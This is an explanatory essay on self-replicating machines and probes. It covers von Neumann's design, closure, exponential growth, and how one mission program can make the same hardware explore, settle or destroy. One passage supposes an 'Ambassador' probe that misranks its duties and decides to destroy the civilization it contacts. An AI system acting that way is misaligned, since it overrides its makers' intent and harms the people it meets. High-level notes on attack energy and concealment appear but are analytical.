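# Self-replicating machines as a dual-use technology: when programming alone sets the purpose

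## What a self-replicating machine is

A self-replicating machine, or replicator, is a machine or program that can produce working copies of itself, which can copy themselves in turn. A robot that builds a replica is not a replicator if the replica cannot build another. The team at a 1980 NASA summer study therefore included a "Fertility Test" in its development plan, in which a first robot builds a second from supplied parts and the second must then build a third. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, published the team's design for a self-copying factory on the Moon, and much of the later engineering literature starts from it.

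The Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work seriously on self-replicating machines, in the late 1940s. Common sense suggests that machines can make only things simpler than themselves. Cars, for example, can't build the assembly line that made them. Von Neumann agreed that this was true of ordinary tools. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes his remark that a machine that stamps out parts is necessarily more complicated than the parts it makes. He asked what a machine would need to make something at least as complicated as itself.

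### Machines, patterns and programs

Replicators come in three kinds, and arguments about one do not always carry over to the others.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, call physical replicators kinematic and define one as a manufacturing system that can make an architecturally identical copy of itself. Von Neumann imagined such a machine in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions on its tape, throws it back if it is wrong, and joins the right ones together. When the new body is complete, the machine copies its tape into it and switches it on.

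Von Neumann could describe this only informally, which would not have convinced a determined sceptic. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested moving the problem onto an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states, and its next state depends on its present state and those of its four neighbours. Von Neumann designed a pattern of states that extends an arm into blank squares and writes a copy of the whole pattern there. This process transfers no material, and even movement is only the deletion of a state in one place and its re-creation in another.

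The third kind is software that copies its own code, within one computer or from one computer to another. Programmers had written simple examples in many languages by the time of the NASA study, and computer worms are now the most familiar example.

### Von Neumann's four properties

The NASA team listed four properties that von Neumann thought a self-reproducing machine should have, as Freitas and Gilbreath record:

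1. *Logical universality.* The machine can work as a general-purpose computer. In technical terms it can simulate a universal Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936, which can run any program. A replicator needs this in order to read long instructions and carry them out.
2. *Construction capability.* The machine can manipulate information, energy and materials of the same sort as those that compose it.
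3. *Constructional universality.* Given a finite number of kinds of parts, and as many of each kind as it needs, the machine can build any finite machine that those parts can form. A machine with this property is a universal constructor.
4. *Self-reproduction.* The universal constructor itself consists of parts from the stock. It is therefore one of the machines that it can build, and it will build one when somebody gives it a description of itself.

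The fourth property follows from the others. Von Neumann designed a general builder with a constructor, a copier and a controller. It copies itself when the tape holds its own description, and the same machine builds something else if given a different description.

A universal constructor is universal only relative to a stock of parts, so it cannot build what those parts cannot form. Von Neumann proved the four properties for his grid, not for physical machines, and not every replicator has all four. Ellery notes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* that later researchers derived self-replicating patterns with no power of universal construction. Such a pattern can copy itself and do little else. Universality is one sufficient route to self-replication, and the one that leaves the machine's uses open.

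### Closure

A machine's self-replication is less interesting the more it finds ready-made. The NASA team imagined a row of finished robots, each lacking only a fuse. One working robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts up. This produces a second working robot, but nearly all the complexity was already in the surroundings. The team's opposite extreme was a machine that could assemble its copy from a hot gas of mixed elements. Humans fall somewhere between, since they rely on a planet that already has food and air. A computer virus is close to the robot with the fuse, because it relies on computers that people have already built.

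In engineering, closure is the share of its own parts, materials and operations that a replicator can supply without outside help. It is hard to achieve because the tools needed to make a machine have parts of their own. A lathe shapes round parts, but it also has a flat bed, gears, a motor and controls, so a shop that makes lathes also needs a milling machine, a drill press and a foundry. Programming a lathe is therefore not enough to make it reproduce itself. Bradley (1980), in *First Attempt To Define A Self-Replicating System*, recalls an impatient member of NASA's Advisory Council who overlooked this when he said that "a lathe can produce a lathe, properly operated". Programmable lathes were already on sale at the time. A dozen or so different machine tools can together make nearly all of their own parts, but someone still has to bring in the metal and electricity, run the tools and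 assemble the parts.

The NASA team gave the condition under which this chase ends. Suppose that making each part requires, on average, *m* further parts that the shop cannot yet make. Those require *m*² more, and so on, so the full list is 1 + *m* + *m*² + … times as long as the original one. If *m* is below 1, the series adds up to 1/(1 − *m*), so at *m* = 0.9 the shop is complete once it has ten times the parts it started with. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends.

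Industry as a whole evidently does achieve closure. American factories together produce everything they contain, which Freitas and Merkle treat as an existence proof for closure of matter and energy. They also cite Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit, which took in ore, coal and rubber and sent out finished cars. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the plant made cars rather than copies of itself. An obvious objection to the wider example is that factories rely on people. Freitas and Merkle answer that a system that makes all of its own structure replicates itself whether people or computers control it. That seems fair as a definition, but it leaves open whether machines could run the whole system alone, which is the third requirement, closure of information. Here they point to computer viruses, which need no human operator but also don't have to mine materials or repair equipment.

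Closure of materials is hardest to achieve for the last few per cent. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram of new factory. For all the compositions they tried, about 90% closure took between 2 and 14 kilograms. Complete closure took 45 kilograms for a pared-down design with 18 chemical elements, and 2,984 for one with 84 elements in roughly the proportions that American industry consumes. The team suggested that it might be cheaper to import the remainder as "vitamins", meaning parts or materials that a replicator needs and cannot make or find in its surroundings. Microchips are the usual candidate, since making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment. Ellery thought a chip foundry was so far beyond what a lunar replicator could build that he considered computing with vacuum tubes instead.

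Freitas and Merkle counted tens of thousands of species of self-replicating software in 2004. Physical machines were still far behind when Ellery reviewed them in 2016. His example of a first step was the RepRap, an open-source 3-D printer that could print its own plastic parts but not its metal rods, motors or electronics, and could not assemble itself.

### Growth

A self-replicating machine differs from other automated factories because it builds copies of itself that also build copies, so the number of factories grows exponentially. The NASA team imagined landing a 100-ton "seed" on the Moon, roughly the combined payload of four Apollo missions. The seed would spend its first year unpacking, then build a complete 100-ton copy of itself every year, and each copy would do the same. After *n* years of doubling there would be 2ⁿ factories, so ten years of doubling would produce 1,024 factories,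 which together could make 102,400 tons of machinery a year.

These are working years. Freitas and Gilbreath count each as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory on the Moon is in the dark half the time. Including the set-up year, the 1,024th factory is finished 22 years after landing. Growth would be faster if all existing factories worked together on the next copy instead of each building its own. The population would then multiply by about 2.7 per working year instead of 2, reaching 33,617 factories in the same 22 years.

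Self-replicating machines can grow exponentially only for a short time. About three billion seed factories would cover the surface of the Moon, and a population that starts with one factory and doubles every year would pass that number during its thirty-second year. This early growth is still enough for most of what people have hoped for or feared from these machines.

Self-replication could greatly reduce the cost of putting machinery on the Moon. Ellery assumed that landing a kilogram there costs $2 million, so delivering a one-ton seed would cost $2 billion. Spread over a thousand copies, that comes to $2,000 per kilogram of machinery, and over a million copies, $2. He left out the cost of designing the seed, which would surely be large, but no improvement in rockets offers savings on that scale.

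In a 1972 lecture that Freitas and Merkle quote, the physicist Freeman Dyson assumed that people would learn in the following century to build a single "egg machine". Given a suitable computer program, the egg would grow into an industrial complex that could build cities, plant gardens, launch spaceships or raise chickens. Dyson thought that, if used wisely, it would relieve both rich and poor nations of their purely economic difficulties.

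The aims of the NASA lunar factory were more practical. On Earth, fuel was getting more expensive and good ores scarcer. The Moon had plenty of minerals, but sending workers there was expensive and dangerous. An ordinary automated factory would eventually wear out or exhaust its site, and people would have to go and replace it, whereas a self-replicating factory could build its own successor. The team wanted the factory to grow until it could meet demand and then switch to making products such as solar power satellites, parts for space habitats and large telescopes. Operators on Earth could change the product by remote control. In the longer term, the team foresaw factories on other planets and probes that would travel from star to star, copying themselves.

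The people who proposed these machines were also uneasy about them. In the same lecture in which he promised an end to scarcity, Dyson warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". The NASA team wrote that a freely replicating system on Earth could compete with human beings for living space and energy, or smother them in its waste. They worried most about small replicators, of 100 kilograms to 10 tons, whose numbers might become almost physically impossible to control unless the designers had taken precautions. They also doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology once somebody had introduced it.

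### Dual use

Dyson's optimism rested on his stated assumption that humans would always control the programs and their execution. Even if he was right, it would still matter which humans had control and what they wanted.

A technology is dual-use if it serves both peaceful and hostile ends, as most heavy industry does. The River Rouge plant made cars and tractors, but also submarine chasers for the Navy. The NASA team listed military, communications and recreational platforms in orbit among the structures a replicating factory could supply, and mentioned "agricultural or military robots" for use on Earth, but did not discuss the military uses at length. Their eventual goal was a "general product factory", a physical version of von Neumann's universal constructor that could be instructed to make anything physically possible, which would almost certainly include weapons.

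Converting a car plant like River Rouge to build warships requires different tooling and crews with different skills, which takes time and is hard to hide. A universal constructor can be converted with new instructions alone. If the instructions go into the seed before it starts copying itself, all 1,024 factories will have them ten years later, with no further work by whoever wrote them.

This suggests that a replicator's program alone could fix its purpose. That is at least plausible for a machine that approaches a universal constructor, within the limits of the parts available, but it is not true of every replicator, since the robot with the fuse can only insert fuses. It could also fail for a near-universal constructor if replication itself favoured some purposes over others, so that later generations came to behave alike whatever their first makers had written.

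## How copying and purpose are separated in the design

The way a replicator's makers organise its instructions determines whether someone can change its purpose without disturbing its ability to copy itself. Von Neumann's design keeps copying and purpose separate. He arrived at it while working on a different question, whether a machine can contain the instructions for building itself.

### The plan that never ends

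*Theoretical Background*, a section of the NASA study, records a common argument that a machine cannot copy itself. The machine would need a description of itself. If that description were part of the machine, it would have to include a description of itself, which would also have to be described, and so on without end.

A machine on von Neumann's grid cannot contain its own description, because the description takes up more squares than the machine. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks completed after von Neumann's death, gives a method for describing any machine on the grid. The description lists the state of every square in a rectangle drawn around the machine, with commas between the entries, and includes a few numbers for the rectangle's size and position. A rectangle of *n* squares therefore needs a description at least 2*n* + 12 squares long.

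Von Neumann's solution was to keep the description outside the machine it describes. The description covers only the machine, and a separate part of the machine copies the description.

### Constructor, copier and controller

The scheme in von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), a lecture he gave in 1948, has three parts:

- *A*, the constructor, reads a description and builds the machine that it describes.
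- *B*, the copier, makes a second copy of any description. It is no more sophisticated than a device that duplicates punched tape.
- *C*, the controller, starts the other two in the right order and joins their products.

Von Neumann called *A*, *B* and *C* together *D*. When *D* receives a description of some machine *X*, written I(*X*), *C* first starts *A*, which builds *X*. Then *C* starts *B*, which copies I(*X*). Finally, *C* inserts the copy into *X* and releases *X*.

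Now let *X* be *D* itself. I(*D*) describes the constructor, the copier and the controller, and nothing else. *A* builds a second *D*, *B* copies I(*D*), and *C* inserts the copy. The offspring has everything its parent had, so it can reproduce in the same way.

The machine uses its description twice. *A* follows it as instructions, and *B* copies it as a string of marks. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that this double use avoids the infinite regress. If *A* had to build the offspring's tape as well as its body, I(*D*) would need to contain instructions for building I(*D*), and the argument against self-replication would succeed. *B* makes those instructions unnecessary because it can copy a tape of any length without a description of it. The scheme also isn't circular, because an engineer could finish designing *D* before writing I(*D*) and then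 inserting it into *D*.

The order of the steps varies between von Neumann's accounts, but the argument works with either order. In lectures from 1949, which form the first part of the 1966 book, *A* uses up the description as it builds, so *B* has to copy it beforehand. In the 1951 text and the second part of the book, the description survives, and *A* builds before *B* copies it.

Von Neumann's design works from a description of the machine on a tape instead of copying the machine directly. A direct copier would have to probe each part to identify it, and probing a live machine could set it working and change it, whereas a tape stays still while it is read. He also suspected that direct copying would lead to logical paradoxes of self-reference. That seems to have been too pessimistic, because *Theoretical Background* describes later work by Laing on machines that inspect themselves and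 build a duplicate from what they find.

The choice between these methods affects what the offspring inherit. A machine that copies its present structure passes on any changes since it was built, whereas von Neumann's machine passes on only what is on its tape. The NASA team thought real replicators should probably use a simple version of von Neumann's method, with one tape that the machine reads twice. In that design, whoever writes the tape determines what every descendant starts with, apart from copying errors.

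Nobody had a working version for about four decades. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first, which he and R. Nobili completed in 1994 on a slightly extended version of the grid.

### Adding another machine to the description

Von Neumann then replaced I(*D*) with I(*D* + *F*), where *F* is any other machine that can be built from the available parts. *A* now builds a new *D* and an *F*. *B* copies the whole tape, and *C* inserts the copy into the new *D*. The system reproduces itself and makes an *F*, and so does each of its descendants. Von Neumann compared this to a gene, which reproduces itself and also prompts production of particular enzymes.

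(The letter *F* comes from the 1951 text and the second part of the 1966 book. In the first part, von Neumann calls the extra machine *D*, the letter that elsewhere stands for *A*, *B* and *C* together.)

The proof holds whatever *F* is for. *A* follows the section about *F* exactly as it follows the section about *D*, and *B* copies both without interpreting either. *Theoretical Background* compares this to a viral infection, in which a living cell follows the virus's DNA and makes virus particles until the cell bursts. A constructor could likewise build machines that harm it.

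The design seems to require that *F* leave the copying machinery alone. Von Neumann had to space the offspring so that neither they nor their *F*s would overlap, because an active machine in the building area could cause "unforeseeable malfunctions". An *F* that broke the constructor or erased the tape before the machine had reproduced would stop that machine from copying itself. The design therefore accommodates only purposes that are compatible with further copying. This excludes few dangerous purposes, since weapons are normally meant for targets other than the factory that makes them.

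Von Neumann also considered what would happen if a single element changed at random. The result depends on where the change falls:

| Where the change falls | Effect |
|---|---|
| In *A*, *B* or *C* itself | The machine usually fails to reproduce completely. A faulty *C*, for example, may not start *A* and *B* at the right time. |
| In the description of *A*, *B* or *C* | The machine produces offspring, but they are usually sterile. |
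| In the description of *F* | The machine and its offspring reproduce as before, but they make a different machine, *F*′, in place of *F*. |

Descendants inherit only changes to the description on the tape. If *F* itself is damaged, the next generation's *F* will still be normal, because *A* builds it from that description.

Von Neumann's reasoning about accidental changes also applies to deliberate ones. Someone can give the machine another purpose by rewriting only the section about *F*, without understanding how the machine reproduces. All later generations then inherit the new purpose, although errors may accumulate over many generations.

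Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding devices that would let a machine edit either section of its own tape in response to its experience, so that its offspring would inherit the changes. The first makers of such a machine would not have fixed its purpose permanently, even if every copy was perfect.

### Bradley's two memories

Bradley turned this separation into an engineering proposal in June 1980. He had visited a machinery manufacturer in Muncy, Pennsylvania, that had a machine shop, a foundry, a woodworking shop, an assembly hall and a toolroom that kept the other machines in repair. With people to run it, the whole complex, except possibly the foundry, seemed able to duplicate itself.

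Bradley proposed replacing the people with "factons", computer-controlled mobile manipulators that would carry work between machines, operate the machines, and assemble the finished parts. He hoped the factons could contain all the numerical control, so that the lathes and milling machines would need no programs of their own. The shop's purpose would then depend almost entirely on the factons' software.

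A shop that can make its own parts can also make many other things. Bradley thought that replication would use only a "vanishingly small fraction" of the parts and structures the shop could make. He gave no calculation, but the claim is reasonable for simple shapes. A lathe that can turn a shaft for its own replacement can also turn shafts of many other lengths and diameters. The shop needs only an addition to its program to make these other things.

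Bradley therefore divided the program memory in two. The *self-replication process memory*, which corresponds to the copying program, contains what the shop needs to reproduce its nucleus (the machine tools and factons). The *external process memory*, which corresponds to the mission program, contains the instructions for making anything else. His examples of external processes include waste disposal, mineral processing, solar power, and transporters that carry replica shops to new sites.

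Maintenance is split the same way. The program that checks the shop's own machines for wear and fits spare parts belongs in the first memory. The program that maintains the external equipment belongs in the second, because it has to suit that equipment.

When the shop reproduces, it copies both memories. Bradley expected the computer components to come from outside, probably blank. The factons would then write their existing programs onto them and verify the result. Every such system would have the same nucleus and copying program. Bradley called systems with different second memories different "species". The term may overstate the difference, since animal species differ throughout their bodies, while an operator could change one of Bradley's species into another by rewriting part of its memory.

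The products of the second memory don't have to be replicators. Bradley noted that a shop could make complex machines that cannot copy themselves and depend on the shop for their supply. A hostile mission would not require self-replicating weapons, because a growing population of shops could make ordinary ones.

Bradley also wanted the shops to check their copying programs against one another. If two copies disagreed, a third or fourth would show which was wrong, and the final test of correctness would be the ability to self-replicate. That test cannot verify the second memory, because a shop with a corrupted or substituted mission program would still reproduce normally, just as von Neumann's machine does after a change to *F*. Comparing the second memories as well would expose one altered copy among many, but not a change made before the copying began.

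Bradley's appendix ends with a warning about a facton with an "aberrant program", which he called a "virus facton". It could visit a self-replicating shop and use the tools there only to build another facton like itself. It would then install its own program in the new one, and both could keep making copies with the shop's materials and energy.

The virus facton can do this because the shop's tools work for whichever facton operates them, which is also what makes the shop so versatile. Bradley wrote that the possibility opened "a large field of problems" in protecting such systems from defects and infection, but he did not propose a solution. His example weakens the idea that the first makers alone decide what a replicator does, because an outsider who got one facton into a shop could divert its output without altering either of the shop's memories.

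### One nucleus with two missions

Suppose two of Bradley's shops stand near a settlement on the Moon, and a supply ship brings both the same metal stock and blank computer parts. The first shop's mission program is to build solar power plants and connect them to the settlement, while the second's is to build vehicles that find the settlement's power plants and cut them up.

| | Power shop | Wrecking shop |
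|---|---|---|
| Machine tools and factons | Identical | Identical |
| Copying program | Identical | Identical |
| Maintenance program for the shop | Identical | Identical |
| Supplies from outside | Identical | Identical |
| Mission program | Build solar plants and connect them | Build cutting vehicles and send them to solar plants |
| Maintenance program for external equipment | Repair panels and cables | Repair vehicles and blades |
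| Equipment outside the shop | Solar plants and cables | Cutting vehicles |

In von Neumann's terms, both shops are the same machine *D*, but one carries the instruction I(*D* + *F*) and the other carries I(*D* + *G*). *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) reduces universal construction to a short formula in which an instruction plus a machine gives a new machine. For the two shops, the machine on the left of the formula is the same and only the instruction differs.

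An inspector who examined the two shops' tools and factons before either shop had built anything else would find no difference. The evidence of each shop's purpose would be in its second memory. Somebody could convert the power shop into a wrecking shop by overwriting that memory and waiting for the factons to build the vehicles, without replacing any tools. The two mission programs might have much in common, since both have to guide vehicles across the same ground and handle the same kind of solar panel.

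### Where the separation is imperfect

The supply ship makes this example simpler than a real case. Von Neumann made a similar simplification with his sea of spare parts, and *From Idea to Reality* points out that his design does not deal with fuel or energy. A shop that has to find its own metal cannot reproduce without equipment to collect it. Bradley counted such "foraging systems" among the external processes, but without a supply ship they are as necessary for copying as the lathe is.

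A mission can also supply material for replication. If the wrecking shop melted down the power plants and used the metal to build more shops, removing the mission program would leave it short of material to copy itself. The two programs would then no longer be independent.

More often, copying and purpose compete for the same material and time. On von Neumann's grid, *F* can add very little work. If *F* fills a rectangle of 1,000 squares, its description takes up at least another 2,000, so each generation must produce at least 3,000 extra squares. John Kemeny, who wrote a popular account of von Neumann's work in 1955, estimated that the machine and its tape would occupy about 200,000 squares. On that estimate, adding *F* increases the work by about 1.5%.

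A physical mission could slow the growth of the population far more. A solar plant might weigh more than the shop that builds it, and the same tools and factons have to make both, so they can't work on the next shop while they are making panels.

Some missions may also damage the machine that carries them out. Hein and Baxter imagine a probe that manufactures a larger aperture for its telescope to see more detail. The probe can make this part, but it ends up worse off overall because the part shifts its centre of mass, which increases fuel use and shortens the probe's life.

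The body also limits which missions are possible, and its designers can narrow those limits. Bradley observed that a self-replicating shop only needs to be able to make its own replica. He suggested a "one-machine shop", in which a single standardised tool would do the turning, milling and drilling. This simplification makes closure easier to achieve, but it is likely to reduce the range of other things the shop can make. His claim about the shop's enormous spare capacity therefore applies better to a well-equipped shop than to the stripped-down version that engineers might find easiest to build first.

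A shop can overcome some of these limits by making new tools. Bradley thought the same factons could add an optical workshop, a hydraulics workshop and eventually a plant for integrated circuits. None of these would have to reproduce itself, because the original shop could build them again wherever they were needed. A mission program could therefore start with instructions for making the equipment the mission requires. This takes time, and it won't work if the site lacks the necessary materials.

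Hein and Baxter's classification of interstellar probes shows how much a machine's purpose can depend on its hardware. They sort probes by objective, but the types also differ in ability. An "Explorer" carries out a science programme planned in advance and can make only predefined spare parts. A "Founder" can use local resources on a large scale, for example to build a habitat for human settlers. New instructions alone could not turn a basic Explorer into a Founder, because it has no equipment for large-scale construction. Its software might also be inadequate, since Hein and Baxter expect an Explorer that relies on pre-trained software to perform poorly in environments unlike its training data.

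Reprogramming in the other direction looks much easier, because a Founder would already have most of what it needed to explore. Its construction equipment could also make many things besides habitats. Giving a replicator more capabilities for its makers' purposes also increases what it could do under a different program.

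## How one probe design could explore, settle or attack

A self-replicating probe needs a factory whatever its purpose, because it has to build the next probe from local material. This makes it much like Hein and Baxter's Founder. A small part of its mission program could then determine whether the probe studies the inhabitants of another planetary system, settles among them or kills them. Two published designs are detailed enough to test how small that part could be.

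### An interstellar design and a near-term one

*A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) adapts Project Daedalus, the British Interplanetary Society's design for an uncrewed fusion-powered craft. Daedalus would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away, without slowing down, but Freitas's version, REPRO, has to stop to find raw materials, which takes far more fuel. Freitas used a doubled Daedalus just for braking and a far larger stage to accelerate it and the payload. At launch REPRO has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes, about 200 times that of Daedalus. Almost 95% of that mass is fuel, and the payload is only 1,000 tonnes.

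Nearly half of the payload is SEED, 443 tonnes of robots and computers that land on a small moon of a giant planet. SEED first spends 500 years building more of itself, because Freitas calculated that at its original size it would need 390,000 years to build a new REPRO. Its mass doubles roughly every 52 years until it becomes FACTORY, a complex of 346,000 tonnes, which takes another 500 years to produce one REPRO. NASA's lunar factory was supposed to double every working year.

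FACTORY has thirteen kinds of robot. Some dig ore, refine it, make parts or assemble them, while others float in the giant planet's atmosphere and collect helium-3 and deuterium for fuel. FACTORY processes 3,860 kilograms of ore a second, or about 60 billion tonnes for each probe, and leaves a pit 20 metres deep and at least 20 kilometres in radius. Six read-only memories each hold a full description of the probe, SEED and FACTORY, with the instructions for building them. Freitas allowed 54 tonnes for the six memories and estimated the description at about 9 × 10¹² bits, little more than a terabyte, which now fits on a memory card.

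Freitas meant REPRO to show that such a probe is plausible, not to serve as a blueprint. He scaled many of its masses from Daedalus or from industry on Earth, often assuming a tenfold improvement.

In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020), Borgue and Hein asked how much of itself a spacecraft under 100 kilograms could copy with current or near-term technology. The body of their probe is about the size of a very large suitcase, with 18 square metres of solar cells attached. A robotic arm collects asteroid material, which the probe turns into "metal clay", a mixture of metal powder and an organic binder. A small printer shapes the clay into parts, and the arm assembles them. The probe can make 47 of its 70 kilograms this way, which Borgue and Hein round to 70%. The other 23 kilograms, mostly computers, sensors, solar cells and other electronics, come from Earth.

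The first probe therefore has to carry spare sets of these components, and it can make only as many copies as it has sets. With ten sets it would weigh about 300 kilograms at launch and could become a fleet of eleven probes weighing 770 kilograms in total. Borgue and Hein thought the approach would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes.

The probe also can't leave the solar system, because its solar cells would be nearly useless far from the Sun and asteroids contain too little uranium for a reactor to replace them. Operators on Earth would handle some of the navigation, because Borgue and Hein judged the AI of 2020 unable to run a large factory by itself. That judgement is probably more outdated now than the rest of the design.

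### The mission cycle

REPRO starts in orbit around Jupiter. It burns its first stage for four years, reaches 12% of the speed of light and coasts for 43 years. It then drops the empty stage, turns round and brakes for about four years.

On arrival it surveys the system for a moon about 100 kilometres across with the right composition. It can also send orbiters, balloons, rocket planes and landers to the planets, partly to look for life. Once it has chosen a moon, SEED lands and starts mining. After about a thousand years of building, FACTORY copies the old memories into new ones and launches the new probe towards another star. The flight takes only about 5% of the cycle. Freitas thought a well-maintained FACTORY might last 5,000 years and launch nine probes.

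Borgue and Hein's probe goes through a similar cycle on a smaller scale, moving between asteroids instead of stars.

Most of these steps are the same in a sterile system and an inhabited one. REPRO mines a small airless moon and the atmosphere of a giant planet, which it can do whether or not anything lives elsewhere in the system. Its makers could therefore program its entire response to life as one conditional instruction, which the computer would run after the survey and before SEED lands.

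### The rule for finding life

Four versions of that instruction would produce four very different probes:

| Instruction if the survey finds life | What the probe does next | Kind of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keep away and stay silent | Watches from a distance and reports home | Observer |
| Make contact | Parks a smaller craft near the planet and answers its signals | Messenger |
| Carry on with settlement | Prepares the planet for colonists | Settler |
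| Destroy it | Makes weapons and uses them | Berserker |

The messenger is usually called a Bracewell probe, after the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell, who proposed it in 1960. He calculated that radio was the sensible way to make contact between civilizations about 10 light years apart, but that probes were better at about 100. In Freitas's description, the probe listens for artificial radio signals and parks in orbit around the planet they come from. When it receives a transmission, it sends back an identical copy to attract attention, and language lessons follow. Freitas suggested that REPRO could eventually send out such messengers. The observer and the messenger need almost the same equipment, since REPRO already has a radio for reporting home, and they differ mainly in whether they also transmit to the planet.

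Hein and Baxter's classification includes two types of probe with restraints on their behaviour. The "Philosopher" plans its own scientific programme in unexplored surroundings and may build replicas to continue the work at other stars. It must respect limits such as planetary protection, which means not contaminating other worlds. The "Ambassador" handles first contact on behalf of humanity. It must ensure humanity's safety and might also obey a Prime Directive, the rule in *Star Trek* against interfering with less developed societies. These two duties could conflict. If the programmer had not ranked them carefully, an Ambassador might conclude that destroying the society it contacted was the safest course for humanity, and attack.

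The makers also have to decide what counts as life. An instruction to leave living planets alone does not protect organisms that the survey fails to recognise. For a hostile probe, the definition affects which planets it attacks. Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) describes the berserkers of Fred Saberhagen's stories as sterilising planets just as advanced life begins to appear. A probe programmed that way would spare a planet of microbes that a less selective berserker would destroy.

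### Harm without hostile intent

A settler could kill as many organisms as a berserker. Hein and Baxter say a Founder might "terraform" a whole planet, modifying its conditions to suit human beings. Suppose it finds a planet with a thin, cold atmosphere and microbes underground. It warms the planet, thickens the air and releases plants from Earth. If the microbes cannot tolerate the new conditions, they die out, even though nobody programmed the probe to harm them. The probe then sends copies of itself to do the same on other planets.

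The program for this settler could be shorter than the program for a harmless one, which needs instructions to look for life, recognise it and give up the planet if it finds any. Without those instructions, a settler will terraform any planet that meets its other requirements, so leaving out hostile commands is not enough to make it safe.

Other peaceful missions have the same problem. The physicist Gregory Matloff, whose ideas Centauri Dreams discusses, has suggested that a civilization might use probes to seed the galaxy with simple organisms, particularly if life is rare. On a planet that already had life, these organisms might displace it. He has also suggested that self-replicating probes could build very large structures in space. Building a shell of collectors around a star might require dismantling asteroids, moons and planets for material.

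The amount of damage can depend on a single number in the copying program. Freitas gave SEED 500 years to grow before it starts building a new probe. With 1,000 years, it would become a factory of 270 million tonnes that could make three probes every two years. With 1,500 years, the factory would be large enough to use up the entire moon in 33 years by building probes. All three versions could start with the same 443 tonnes of equipment and the same mission program, but the consequences for neighbours with an interest in that moon would be very different.

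### An unarmed probe as a weapon

Anything that travels between stars in decades carries enormous energy. The kinetic energy of a mass *m* moving at speed *v* is ½*mv*². For one tonne at a tenth of the speed of light:

½ × 1,000 kg × (3 × 10⁷ m/s)² ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ joules

Relativity adds less than 1%. A megaton of TNT releases about 4.2 × 10¹⁵ joules, so the tonne carries about 108 megatons of energy, roughly twice the yield of the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. This comparison covers only energy. A one-tonne object would probably break up high in an atmosphere like Earth's, and its effects on the ground would differ from those of a bomb.

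REPRO is faster and much heavier. At 12% of the speed of light, each tonne carries about 156 megatons of kinetic energy. If the probe did not brake, it would arrive with its braking fuel unused, giving it a total mass of 107,000 tonnes and about 17 million megatons of kinetic energy. Its makers could turn it into a weapon without adding a warhead, by cancelling the braking burn and steering the probe at a planet.

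A probe that hits a planet cannot build a factory, so a civilization that wanted both replication and bombardment would need some probes to stop and build factories, and some of the probes from those factories to hit planets. A civilization that wanted only one bombardment would have no reason to build REPRO, since Daedalus does not need to brake and would be much cheaper. A single impact is dangerous because of the probe's speed, and replication increases the danger by supplying more projectiles.

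By contrast, the thrusters Borgue and Hein chose for their probe can change its speed by at most about 160 metres a second. That would give the 70-kilogram probe 0.9 million joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as 200 grams of TNT releases. The probe could still hit something with much more energy, because objects in different orbits can meet at several kilometres a second, but so could any satellite. Its robotic arm may be more worrying, because a machine that can come alongside an asteroid and take pieces off it might be able to do the same to a spacecraft.

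### What an attacker needs

So far the explorer and the attacker have differed only in their programs, but attacking a real planet would probably take more than a change of program.

A probe attacking Earth at a tenth of the speed of light would cover a distance equal to Earth's diameter in less than half a second. Earth moves at about 30 kilometres a second, so a probe that arrived an hour late would miss by more than eight Earth diameters. An explorer also has to navigate precisely, but it can make its final corrections after slowing down. An attacker that doesn't slow down needs sensors, thrusters and computers that can correct its course at full speed.

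*Concealment.* Unlike an explorer, an attacker has reason to hide its approach if its victims can fight back. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) cites the engineer Robert Zubrin's estimate that astronomers could detect X-rays from a fusion engine about one light year away. REPRO would begin braking about a quarter of a light year from its destination, so inhabitants with good X-ray telescopes might have more than three years' warning. A probe that never braked would give no such warning, because it would coast the whole way with its engine off.

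After landing, FACTORY would have to operate for centuries in the victims' own planetary system. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery wrote that a self-replicating machine needs a size "that is not readily concealed". In his 2025 paper, however, he argues that the remains of asteroid mining would be hard to tell apart from the results of natural processes. A factory might therefore escape notice if nobody in the system could yet look closely. Humans have been able to inspect other planets and moons at close range only since the 1960s.

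*Survival.* An explorer has to withstand radiation, dust and breakdowns, but an attacker may also have to withstand people trying to destroy it. Three of REPRO's six memories go into separate rock vaults on the far side of the moon so that an accident at FACTORY can't destroy them all, and this might also help them survive a bombardment. FACTORY would be an easy target, since it stays in one place for centuries and has no defences.

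A probe sent to explore can collect much of the information needed for an attack. Ellery argues that a civilization afraid of its neighbours would explore comprehensively to gain military intelligence. A survey that records where the inhabitants live, what they can build and which moons they have reached would help both scientists and anyone choosing targets.

How closely a hostile probe could match an explorer's design therefore depends largely on its victims. A hostile REPRO would need neither concealment nor defences if it were attacking microbes, plants and animals, or people without telescopes or spacecraft. It could land SEED as usual and have FACTORY build weapons. Its hull, engines, robots and copying program could be identical to an explorer's when it left home. Its memory would hold a different rule about life, along with plans for the weapons unless its computers could design them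 after arrival.

The claim is much weaker if the target civilization has comparable technology. The attacker would need better guidance and ways to hide and to survive a counterattack. FACTORY could build this equipment too, but only after it landed, when the defenders might already have seen it. A designer who expected such a war would probably build a different spacecraft.

### The deadly-probes scenario

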